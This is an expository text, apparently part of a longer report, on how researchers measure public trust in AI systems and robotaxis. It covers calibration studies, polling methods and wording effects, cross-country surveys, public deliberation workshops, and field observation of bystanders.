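In *Certified But Imperfect*, an online study that the company OwnYourAI summarises, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust and reduced their vigilance at first, but both effects diminished once they had used the system. This is fairly reassuring for products whose faults show up in ordinary use. A robotaxi's most dangerous faults rarely show up that way, so a misleading certificate could influence passengers for much longer.

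Explanations describe how a machine reached a decision, but the user still has to work out what this implies about its performance. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed studies with mixed results on whether explanations help. Visual explanations improved calibration in one, explanations of individual decisions had no effect in another, and in a third, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable. They also cite an experiment in which giving people more information about a system made them worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

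In the student support experiment, the effect of explanations on trust depended on whether participants made their own decision before seeing the prediction. Among those who did, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance, so there is no sign that they helped people spot wrong predictions, even in the group where they accompanied higher trust.

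Telling people what a system can and cannot do may work better. In one study in the review, this increased trust in both a more capable and a less capable autonomous vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. A researcher who looked only at trust ratings for the less capable vehicle might have concluded that the information was dangerous.

### How researchers measure calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues found 96 papers that tested ways to calibrate trust. They included a study only if it compared people's trust with how good the system was. An experiment that showed only that an explanation raised trust did not qualify, because that result doesn't show whether the system deserved the increase.

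Most of these studies compared a reliable system with an unreliable one and treated trust as calibrated if people trusted the reliable one more. Such a difference shows that people can tell the systems apart, but they might still trust both too much.

Other studies used the correlation between trust and reliability, which can also miss overtrust. Suppose a woman tries three robots that are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and guesses 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though she overestimated every robot by 20 percentage points.

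Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images participants ought to delegate. This comparison can detect over-reliance, but Wischnewski and colleagues note that people may delegate just to save work. It is therefore a better measure of appropriate reliance than of calibrated trust.

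To show that someone trusts a machine too much, researchers need to measure trust and trustworthiness on the same scale. Schaefer's percentage questions allow this, at least for the part of trust that involves predicting what the machine will do.

People in the reviewed studies generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Some studies also found that people overrated poor systems and underrated good ones, as we would expect if unsure people give answers near the middle of the scale. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and many of the laboratory studies recruited students. The reviewed studies are therefore weak evidence of how well passengers and pedestrians judge real robotaxis.

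Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed research from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. They sorted the competing concepts into those about beliefs, intentions and actions. Ruth and Daniel, for example, could have the same belief about the robot and both intend to follow it only when it is right, yet act differently. Spillner and colleagues likewise recommend measuring both trust and reliance wherever possible.

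A more recent criticism is that some decisions have no clear right answer against which to judge people's trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems but limiting in open-ended ones, where people and AI tools have to work out together what is uncertain. Whether a jumper can go in the dryer is a well-specified question, but whether a robotaxi is right to wait ten seconds for a man who is only chatting at the kerb is less clear. The passenger may call the wait a mistake while the man is glad of it, and until someone decides whose view counts, nobody can say how much trust the car's caution deserves.

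### Whether researchers should try to raise trust

In *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (2025), Giacomo Zanotti argues that responsible design should not aim for trust. One reason is that trust depends on many contextual and non-rational influences that may have little to do with whether a system is trustworthy. Zanotti does not object to the idea of trustworthy AI, which he and Schiaffonati had earlier defended in *Keep Trusting* against Thomas Metzinger's charge that it is nonsense.

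Good evidence supports Zanotti's premise. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that chatbots often gain trust through the way designers shape the interaction, without having shown that they deserve it. Some studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' review found that people trusted a machine more if it seemed more human, though seeming human does not make a machine more reliable.

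Passengers' trust can conflict with other people's safety. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians. A company that tried to maximise its riders' trust might therefore put pedestrians at greater risk. This seems a stronger objection than the general point about irrational influences, because it would apply even if every rider were rational.

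Metzinger also made a political accusation, quoted by Everett and colleagues, that frameworks like the European guidelines are "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". This differs from Ryan's worry that talk of trustworthy machines shifts responsibility away from their makers, since a company could accept full responsibility and still use the label as advertising. But a standard can be good even if a company uses it for publicity. It matters more whether failing to meet the standard has consequences. A rule that keeps a car off the freeway until its maker has fixed a fault protects people whether or not the company boasts about complying.

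Patricia Kahr and Abraham Bernstein go further in *Enough With Trust!* (2026), a paper about AI systems that help people make decisions. According to the University of Zurich's summary, they argue that trust has become the default measure of success in this research despite poor methods and frequent misinterpretation, and that researchers should instead use frameworks that better capture responsible and meaningful collaboration between people and AI.

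The laundry example supports them up to a point. To find out whether the robot is helping Ruth, counting correctly dried clothes is more useful than asking about her trust. But a pedestrian is not collaborating with a robotaxi, and a citizen who opposes its permit may never encounter one. Their fear or confidence matters even if it affects no decision the car helps them make. A count of good decisions would miss the problem of a man who is afraid to cross his street, particularly if he stays at home because of it.

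The main argument for raising trust is that unwarranted distrust also does harm. *One Strike and I'm Out*, by the market research institute NIM, describes "algorithm aversion", in which people reject algorithms that would benefit them. Suppose that human-driven taxis in a city injured 10 people per million miles and robotaxis injured 6. If distrust kept 2.5 million miles of travel a year in human-driven taxis, it would cause about 10 extra injuries a year. If a mistaken belief were behind that distrust, researchers would have a good reason to try to correct it.

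Everett and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the potential benefits of AI will only be achieved if people trust it. People often rely on things they do not trust, and the injuries in this example depend on which car people take. Everett and colleagues also warn against assuming that more trust is always better, and argue that people should trust a system only as far as it deserves. Yet Wischnewski and colleagues noticed that in many papers on health care, researchers tried to increase trust regardless of what the systems could do.

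One way to tell whether a method corrects people's trust or merely persuades them is to check whether it would lower trust in a bad machine. Publishing independently checked collision figures should increase trust in a safe robotaxi and reduce trust in a dangerous one. A soothing voice would probably make both seem safer. Researchers could test a message by giving it to people about to ride in a safe or dangerous simulated car, then checking whether it brought their expectations closer to that car's record.

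Even accurate information might not remove all distrust, and it should not have to. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* argues that distrust can be reasonable towards a system that meets every criterion for trustworthy AI, and that people should sometimes cultivate it to protect their autonomy. A woman may accept that a robotaxi is safer than her own driving and still avoid it because she does not want a company to know where she goes. Better collision figures would give her no reason to change her mind.

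## What opinion polls show and what they measure

Laboratory studies usually recruit students or volunteers, so they cannot show how common a view is in a whole country. Researchers use opinion polls to estimate that. In November 2026, for example, the polling company YouGov estimated in *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars. The usefulness of such an estimate depends on who answered and on the exact question.

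### From a thousand answers to a country

In an ideal poll, every adult in the country has the same chance of selection. If a pollster picks $n$ people at random and a share $p$ of the population holds some view, then in about 95 samples out of 100 the result will be within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share. This is the margin of error. For 1,000 people and a view that half the population holds, it is 3.1 percentage points either way. For a view that 10% hold, it is 1.9 points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the United States about as well as they can represent Toronto.

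Real samples never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose half of a country's adults are over 50, but only 300 of the 1,000 people in a sample are. If 80% of the older people and 60% of the younger ones are uneasy about robotaxis, the raw result is 66%. Counting each older person more heavily, so that each group counts for half, raises the figure to 70%.

Weighting makes a poll less precise, because the result depends more on a few people. YouGov surveyed 1,112 US citizens online between 1 and 5 May for *Driverless Cars* (2026). The weights ranged from 0.051 to 6.507, so one person's answers could count more than 120 times as much as another's. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample of 620 people. The margin of error is therefore 3.9 points, the figure YouGov gives. It would be 2.9 points without weighting.

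The true margin of error may be larger than 3.9 points, because the formula assumes that the pollster chose people at random, and YouGov's respondents signed up to answer surveys. Weighting can correct for age, education or past votes, but not for differences that the pollster has not measured. If people who join online panels are more willing to try new technology, the poll will understate unease about robotaxis. Surveying more panel members would reduce the calculated margin of error but not this bias. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, avoids some of this problem by inviting a random sample of addresses to join its panel, though many of the people it invites decline.

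Polls can disagree even about facts. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of US adults had ever ridden in a driverless car. Four months later, Pew Research Center (2026) found 5%. The TBD National Center at the University of Texas, which surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found about 7%. The share of people who have *ever* ridden in a driverless car cannot halve in four months, so the gap between Gallup and Pew must come from the polls themselves.

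Wording may explain part of the gap. Pew asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car?", which sounds like a question about habits, so someone who took a robotaxi once on holiday might say no. In other polls, some people may count a car as driverless if it steers itself on the motorway while its owner watches the road.

### The same people, different questions

All the answers in the table below come from YouGov's May 2026 US poll, so differences between the rows cannot be due to different samples. The remaining respondents in each row were unsure or, in the first row, saw no difference.

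| Question | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" | Driverless car: 7% | Car driven by an average person: 65% |
| "How worried are you, if at all, about the use of driverless cars?" | Not very or not at all: 25% | Very or somewhat: 69% |
| How safe they would feel as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars | Safe: 27% | Unsafe: 62% |
| How safe they would feel as a passenger in a driverless car | Safe: 29% | Unsafe: 61% |
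| Whether they would support allowing driverless taxis in their city or town | Support: 31% | Oppose: 51% |
| Whether they would want to ride in a driverless car | Would, or already have: 36% | Would not: 55% |

A newspaper could accurately report that 7% of Americans favour driverless cars or that 36% do, depending on which question it used.

These totals also show that at least 17% of the sample were willing to ride in a driverless car without having said that it was as safe as one driven by an average person. While 7% thought the driverless car was safer and 12% saw no difference, 36% wanted to ride in one or already had. The additional people may be curious, or think the extra risk is small. Their willingness to rely on the car does not show that they judge it safer than the alternative.

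None of those questions contained the word "trust". YouGov used the word in two polls in 2025, when it asked people in Britain and the United States similar questions.

| | Britain (1,000 adults, 14 October) | United States (1,002 adults, 29 August) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust driverless taxis "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 17% | 22% |
| Would be comfortable in one, at least in good weather | 34% | 40% |
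| Would choose one over a human-driven taxi at the same price and convenience | 6% | 9% |

In the YouGov poll of Britain, twice as many people were comfortable with driverless taxis in at least some weather as trusted them. The YouGov poll of Americans shows nearly as large a gap. These answers may be consistent. Philosophers say that we usually trust someone to do something in particular, and a person might trust a car to drive in sunshine but not in fog. She can't easily express that when answering a general question about trust.

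Few people chose the driverless taxi, but they were choosing between it and a taxi with a human driver. Someone who trusts both might choose the human driver because she likes to chat or wants him to keep his job.

Questions about permission are different because they ask people to answer as citizens. On 29 January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads". Only 20% thought they should, and 62% thought they should not. YouGov then asked the same people how willing they would be to ride in one if the cars were allowed, and 23% were willing. The two results may be close partly because of the order of the questions, since people who have just said that driverless cars should not be allowed may feel inconsistent if they then say they would ride in one.

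Answers also depend heavily on the conditions in the question. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Liaison Strategies poll which found that Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. If the pollster had asked only whether Waymo should be allowed to test there, neither a yes nor a no would have accurately represented people who supported testing only with a driver.

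People may also object to the driverless cars of 2026 without objecting to future ones. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with driverless cars but tend to think they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. In the American poll, 7% thought riding in a driverless car was safer today than riding with an average human driver. When asked about fifty years from now, 30% thought the driverless car would be safer, close to the 34% who thought the human driver would be.

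### Objections that are not about the car

People can oppose robotaxis for reasons other than distrust. When YouGov asked Americans to pick the disadvantages of driverless taxis from a list, 59% chose technical malfunctions and 59% chose job losses for human drivers. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons fear job losses most. Someone who thinks robotaxis drive perfectly has more reason to expect them to replace taxi drivers, so better driving could strengthen that person's opposition to permitting them.

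HealthDay (2026) describes a University of California San Diego study of 4,631 Americans whom Pew surveyed in late 2021. More than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car. Most also worried about job losses, and many thought the cars could worsen income inequality. Few of the respondents could have used a driverless car at the time, but their answers suggest that publishing better safety figures would not address many people's objections.

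### Whether opinion is changing

News reports often describe the public as warming to robotaxis or turning against them. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported on 1 October that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many were not ready to give up driving completely. Confirming such a shift requires asking the same question at two dates and finding a change large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

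YouGov has asked Americans twice how enthusiastic they are about the development of driverless cars. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), for which it polled 1,164 citizens in September, 25% were very or somewhat enthusiastic. By May 2026 this had risen to 32%. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is larger than for either poll alone:

$$\sqrt{3.7^2 + 3.9^2} \approx 5.4$$

A rise of 7 points is therefore probably real, although the true increase could be as small as 2 points. The rise is in enthusiasm, which is not the same as trust.

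The motoring organisation AAA does ask about trust, but its results are harder to interpret. Kelley Blue Book reports that in AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of Americans said they would trust a self-driving car, compared with 9% in 2024 and 15% in 2022. AAA surveyed 888 adults, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for a result of 50% and about 3 points for a result of 13%. If the earlier samples were similar, the increase from 9% to 13% is only just larger than we would expect from chance, and the drop from 15% to 13% could easily be chance.

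People can also become more convinced that a technology is coming without becoming keener on it, as seems to have happened with driverless cars. Gallup found that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Over the same period, the share who considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the road fell from 18% to 13%, and the share who would own or lease one stayed at 19%.

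Knowing more about the technology may not make people trust it much more. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports results from J.D. Power, a market research company. In 2026, 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but the company's index of confidence in automated vehicles had not changed.

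The kind of vehicle matters more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found in its yearly surveys of US drivers that comfort with fully automated trains and subways had increased while comfort with robotaxis had declined. Drivers also increasingly preferred and trusted cars that help with steering and speed but need constant supervision. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board.

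Familiarity could explain this, since Londoners have ridden the Docklands Light Railway without a driver in the cab since 1987. But driving a train is also an easier task, because the train runs on rails and the system doesn't need to predict whether someone at the kerb is about to step out.

Questions about AI in general are a poor substitute for questions about a particular machine. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 Americans and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Yet enthusiasm for driverless cars, which depend on AI, rose during the last part of that period.

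### Whether riding changes people's minds

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who have not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Among riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else. Only about 250 respondents can have been riders, so the 40% is uncertain by at least 6 points, but the 35-point gap is much too large to be sampling error.

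The ride may have reassured riders, or they may have taken it because they were already comfortable. Out of every 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of those are very comfortable, as are about 48 of the other 950. So roughly 30% of very comfortable people have ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind and self-selection explained the whole gap, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to ride. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one for a service that operates in a few cities and that most customers have to seek out.

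Pew's wording could widen the gap further. Someone who tried a robotaxi, hated it and never took another might truthfully answer no when asked whether she "ever" rides in one. Pew would then count her as a non-rider, and the remaining riders would look more satisfied than everyone who had tried the service.

Income may also matter. In YouGov's American poll, 19% of people with family incomes above $100,000 were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 38% of those below $50,000. If richer people take more taxis, including driverless ones, riders would be less worried than other people even if the rides did nothing to reduce their worry.

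Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because most residents did not choose to have robotaxis in their city. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports that Americans in cities where Waymo operates are more likely to accept autonomous vehicles. According to GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), 30% of Californian consumers were very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 17% across the United States. YouGov found a similar pattern in May 2026, when 22% of people in the western states were very worried, compared with 44% in the Northeast. That difference is well outside the margin of error, even with only 255 and 198 people in the two groups.

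But Waymo chose its cities and had good reasons to start where people were likely to welcome it. Californians may also have been keener on new technology long before the cars arrived. Having the service nearby doesn't win over most people, either. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service and that most doubted its safety. Because so few had ridden, these results don't show that riding fails to reassure people.

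A lottery would answer the question better than any of these comparisons. Researchers could recruit people who have never ridden, give a randomly chosen half of them free rides, and poll everyone a month later. They would have to include the winners who never took their ride, because leaving them out would again select for people who were already willing to ride. It seems likely that rides reassure some people, but nobody will know how many until someone runs this experiment.

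### Trust in companies and regulators

Public trust also includes trust in the companies that run the machines and the authorities that permit them. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which people were more wary of AI than impressed by it, and also distrusted the executives promoting it. If trust in a machine is really trust in its makers, as some philosophers think, this distrust should make people less willing to trust robotaxis.

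The evidence is mixed on whether people's opinions of a company predict their willingness to use its self-driving cars. In an Ohio State survey, people's willingness to travel in self-driving cars was related to how competent they thought the manufacturer was, but hardly at all to how much integrity they thought it had. More recently, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company had worsened while more of them were considering using it.

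The divergence between those two trends does not show that opinion of a company is irrelevant to willingness to ride, because different people may be behind each trend. Suppose Waymo opens in Denver. Some residents who had never thought about it start considering a ride, while people elsewhere read about a blocked fire engine and think worse of the company. Both trends would appear in the national figures even if each person's willingness to ride depended entirely on their opinion of Waymo. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see whether their willingness changes with their opinion. An impression of a brand is also an imprecise measure of trust, since someone can dislike a company's advertising and still expect it to maintain its cars' brakes.

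Trust in regulators is even harder to infer from polls about regulation. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Americans wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted them much more regulated. Some may distrust the cars, and others the companies. They may also have some confidence in the officials who would enforce new rules, since there is little point in asking for rules from a regulator they consider ineffective. A poll could separate these views by asking whether people expect their state to take an unsafe car off the road, then checking whether those who do are more willing to ride in a driverless car.

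California's freeway ban in November 2026 would have been a good time to ask such a question. The ban showed that Waymo's cars had failed, but also that a regulator was checking them. A resident who trusted the regulator might have thought worse of the cars on freeways and felt safer about them everywhere else.

### Comparing countries

YouGov found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities it compared. The largest recent comparison, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), covers about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, but not Britain. Its data come from the International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of national research institutes, which asked "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10. On average across the countries, 57% of adults gave a score from 0 to 3, which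 the researchers count as uncomfortable. That share was highest in the Philippines and above average in the United States, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most.

These figures are not directly comparable with Pew's finding that 71% of Americans would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, because Pew offered no midpoint. A person with mixed feelings had to choose between "somewhat comfortable" and "not too comfortable", but on the international scale could choose 5 and count as neither comfortable nor uncomfortable.

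A scale from 0 to 10 creates a different problem for comparing countries. If people in one country tend to avoid the ends of any scale, fewer of them will score 3 or below, and they will seem more comfortable than they are. Translation can also distort the comparison, because the nearest word to "comfortable" may suggest physical ease in one language and peace of mind in another. Without evidence that the question measures the same thing in both countries (measurement invariance), a modest gap between them may reflect response habits or translation rather than a difference in comfort.

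The fieldwork also ran from late 2022 to early 2026, a period in which robotaxis went from rare to common in several American cities. The United States took part in 2024. Two countries surveyed two years apart might differ partly because opinion everywhere changed in between.

Bautista and colleagues estimate that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI's effect on jobs. People within each country disagree so much that knowing where someone lives does not help much in predicting their opinion. Countries still differ, however, with about 43% of Finns worried about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 82% of Filipinos. In the kind of model the researchers used, a between-country share of 6% is compatible with about 35% of adults being uncomfortable in one country and 77% in another.

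Poll results can depend more on which question is asked than on which country it is asked in. In YouGov's two polls from 2025, Britons and Americans differed by 5 points on trust and 6 on comfort, but within each country the results for trust and comfort differed by 17 or 18 points. A journalist who compared British answers about trust with American answers about comfort would report a national difference of 23 points, about three-quarters of which would come from the wording.

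Ranking countries by their overall trust in AI can be misleading, as Japan shows. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares how far people in more than 30 countries agreed with eight statements about AI in 2025, including statements about trust, excitement and nervousness. Agreement was very high in Indonesia and China and consistently among the lowest in Japan. Yet Japan is one of the countries where people are most at ease with driverless cars and robotic surgery. Japanese people may be unexcited by AI in general but fairly relaxed about machines that do a specific job. Or they may be less inclined than Indonesians to agree with a pollster's statements, which would lower their scores for both trust and nervousness.

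## What interviews, public deliberation and field studies add

Interviewers can ask people why they are worried about driverless cars, which pollsters usually don't do, and the answers may be ones the researchers had not thought of. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) describes workshops on self-driving vehicles that the UK government held in 2018. Participants raised worries that a passenger could have even if the car drove perfectly. They imagined a passenger falling ill on the way, and some, especially women, worried about sharing a car with strangers.

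### Interviews and group discussions

An interviewer usually works from a short list of topics but follows up on whatever the person raises. In a focus group, several people discuss the topics and react to each other. The researchers then transcribe the recordings and code them, which means labelling each passage by what it is about. Choosing a label takes judgement. When a participant in Abergavenny asked whether "we lose all transport" if the internet fails, one coder might have chosen "reliability" and another "dependence on technology".

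To check their coding, two people can label the same passages independently. Suppose each reads 100 remarks and labels ten as being about trust, but only five of these are the same. They also agree that 85 remarks are not about trust, so they agree on 90 out of 100. That sounds impressive, but if each had picked ten remarks at random, they could have expected to agree on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

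$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders score (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Trust is hard to identify consistently in text. For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) collected 197,618 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Five people labelled each post in a sample of about 3,000 as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. They agreed 70% of the time on average, but their multi-rater kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and used language models to label the remaining posts. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced, and personal experience was the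 most common reason for either. Such posts show what people write without being prompted by a researcher, but Reddit's users don't represent the general public, and views of chatbots are a poor guide to views of robotaxis.

Two coders can agree on every label and still misunderstand a speaker. For example, both might label "I'd trust it on a motorway" as trust when the speaker only meant that motorways are easy to drive on.

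Group discussions are particularly good at showing that people understand the same words differently. By law, automated vehicles in Great Britain will have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers asked 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk what "careful and competent" meant to them. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, in six workshops of 11 to 15 people.

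Most of the drivers thought that most British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they spoke of frequent crashes and impatient drivers. This matters for polls that compare a driverless car with an average human driver, because someone who is afraid of human drivers could think the driverless car is safer but still too dangerous.

Participants described good driving as behaviours such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, and did not naturally think in terms of casualty statistics. Some wanted the standard to include consideration for others or common sense. A robotaxi with an excellent collision record could therefore disappoint them if it edged towards people on a crossing.

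They also objected to manufacturers judging the safety of their own cars, often before anyone had raised the subject. In a survey afterwards, 35 of the 84 said that independent certification or audits would be the most trustworthy evidence of safety, while 16 chose real-world safety records. The spontaneous objections are probably the better evidence, because the workshops included an exercise in sorting types of evidence, which could have influenced the survey answers.

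The main weakness of interviews and focus groups is that people's explanations of their attitudes may be wrong or incomplete. A man who says he opposes robotaxis because of job losses may be embarrassed to admit that the cars frighten him. In a focus group, a confident speaker can also affect what others are willing to say.

### Public deliberation

Many people have never thought much about self-driving vehicles, so a poll may record little more than their first reaction. In public deliberation, organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, inform them about a subject, let them question experts, and record their views before and after.

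The UK's 2018 dialogue took place in Abergavenny, Glasgow, Leeds, Millbrook and Milton Keynes. Recruiters mostly went door to door and filled quotas for characteristics such as age, ethnicity, driving habits and attitude to technology. They described the topic only as "the future of transport" to avoid attracting mainly people interested in self-driving cars. Participants could earn £300 for attending an evening, a full day and a half day between October and December, and 158 people completed at least two of these sessions. They questioned specialists, considered three possible futures and drew up principles for the government. At three of the locations, some also tried a simulator, a self-driving pod or a highly automated car.

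Participants voted on the same questions at each stage. The appendices to *CAV public acceptability dialogue* include the results.

| Expected a positive impact on | At recruitment | After workshop 1 | After workshop 2 | After workshop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 127 of 154 (82%) | 99 of 154 (64%) | 98 of 148 (66%) | 109 of 150 (73%) |
| Themselves and their family | 124 of 154 (81%) | 85 of 153 (56%) | 96 of 147 (65%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |

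People's views became less positive after the first workshop and only partly recovered, but few people turned against the technology. The number who expected it to harm society rose from 8 to 19 after the first workshop, then fell to 13 by the end.

This result is some evidence against the idea that people will welcome self-driving vehicles once they know more about them. But the first votes may have been too positive, since people may give more polite answers to a recruiter on the doorstep than on a keypad. The study also had no comparison group that voted four times without attending the workshops.

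Participants voted on impact, but their discussions dealt more directly with trust. They wanted proof of safety, clear rules about who is accountable after an accident, and new bodies to oversee the industry. These are mostly conditions for trusting companies and the government, and a questionnaire about the car alone would have missed them.

McCool reports that people sounded more negative in discussion than in their votes. Both may be accurate, because people spend more time discussing what worries them than what they already like. Specialists could answer many of the participants' questions, but the answers often raised new ones. Younger participants were more alert to data security, while many older ones were excited about being able to get around, although the organisers had expected younger people to be more open to the technology. The sample was too small to rule out differences between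 age groups, but these conversations show why age might be a poor guide to anyone's opinion.

Jack Stilgoe, who helped design and run the dialogue, explains in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions* that it treated people as citizens, whereas most earlier research had treated them as potential consumers. One participant asked, "What if someone doesn't want a driverless car?" A poll about willingness to ride would count that person as unwilling but not record their worry about losing the choice.

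### Whether briefing people steers them

Any briefing influences people, and McCool describes how this one may have done so. The government was in charge, and the exercises encouraged participants to consider other people's points of view, which probably led them to talk more about fairness. A poster about shared vehicles may have made sharing seem a more important part of the future. To limit bias, a group from industry, charities and universities reviewed the materials.

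The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) shows stronger signs of steering participants' views. In 2022, 241 people in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton took part in workshops over three weeks and rode in self-driving vehicles. Afterwards, 71% said they were less worried about using one. The most influential information was that human error contributes to a high percentage of collisions. After hearing this, participants generally took for granted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer.

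To judge whether the vehicles were safer, participants needed to compare how often the software and human drivers crash over the same distance on similar roads. The statistic does not provide that comparison. Software does not get drunk or tired, but it may make mistakes that people would not, and the percentage would be the same no matter how many it made.

Participants also became more likely to believe, wrongly, that vehicles could already legally drive themselves in limited areas with human oversight. The share who thought this rose from 30% before the workshops to 49% afterwards and 72% six months later. The Department for Transport suggests that they may have been thinking of trials like the one they had joined. The 72% figure is uncertain because only 127 people answered, compared with 222 at the start.

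In the 2026 workshops, people became more supportive of the "careful and competent" standard after seeing a graph that placed it well above average driving. The Department for Transport acknowledges that the graph may have produced more support than the phrase alone would have. Showing the graph was fair because it made clear what the government meant, but people were supporting the standard in the graph, and their support would not carry over to a weaker one with the same name.

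Researchers could measure steering by varying the order of the briefing. Half of the groups, chosen at random, might begin with the figure on human error and the other half with an account of robotaxis driving into roadworks. Everyone would see both by the end, so if the two halves reached different conclusions, the order would have influenced them.

The purpose of deliberation is also open to question. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, criticise a model of public engagement in which awareness leads to acceptance and then to adoption. One aim of the 2022 exercise was to increase public awareness. An independent evaluation, the Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), found that the 2018 dialogue had influenced government strategy, particularly on how to communicate about the technology. Better communication is useful, but people who asked for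 tougher oversight might reasonably have hoped for more than this.

Unlike an open consultation, public deliberation includes people who would never have volunteered an opinion. In August 2026, the UK government invited the public, experts and industry to comment on safety standards for self-driving technology (Burnett, 2026, *The UK government has opened a consultation on self-driving technology*). An open invitation like this can produce good arguments, but it is a poor way to find out how common a view is, because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply.

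### Watching bystanders

Pedestrians may be wrong about how they would behave near a driverless car, so some researchers observe them directly. In *Ghost Driver*, a 2016 study with 67 participants, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat so that the car looked empty. They took it to a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout, where they filmed people who encountered it and gave them questionnaires. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out.

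When a pedestrian crosses smoothly in front of a self-driving car, it is hard to tell whether he trusted the car or saw that it was moving slowly enough for him to jump clear. This ambiguity is the main weakness of field observation, and it also affects research on delivery robots. In 2024 Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti published a study of video recordings of robots on public streets. They found that many people ignored the robots or adjusted to them only briefly, and argued that the robots got through because people made room for them. People who step aside for a robot may be polite or may not trust it to go around them.

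The people observed in these field studies had not agreed to meet a robot, and asking them first would have changed how they behaved. Researchers can blur faces in their recordings and ask for permission afterwards, but by then the encounter has happened. Filming a delivery robot that was going to be there anyway is easier to justify than sending a car towards a crossing for an experiment. Companies developing self-driving cars face a similar objection because, as Stilgoe points out, they use public roads as their laboratories.

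Some bystanders obstruct or attack the machines. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They opposed the cars but relied on them to stay still while someone approached. A person can therefore count on a robotaxi's safety system while objecting to the robotaxi's presence. When a crowd in the same city set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, some may have been angry with technology companies and others may have joined in for excitement.

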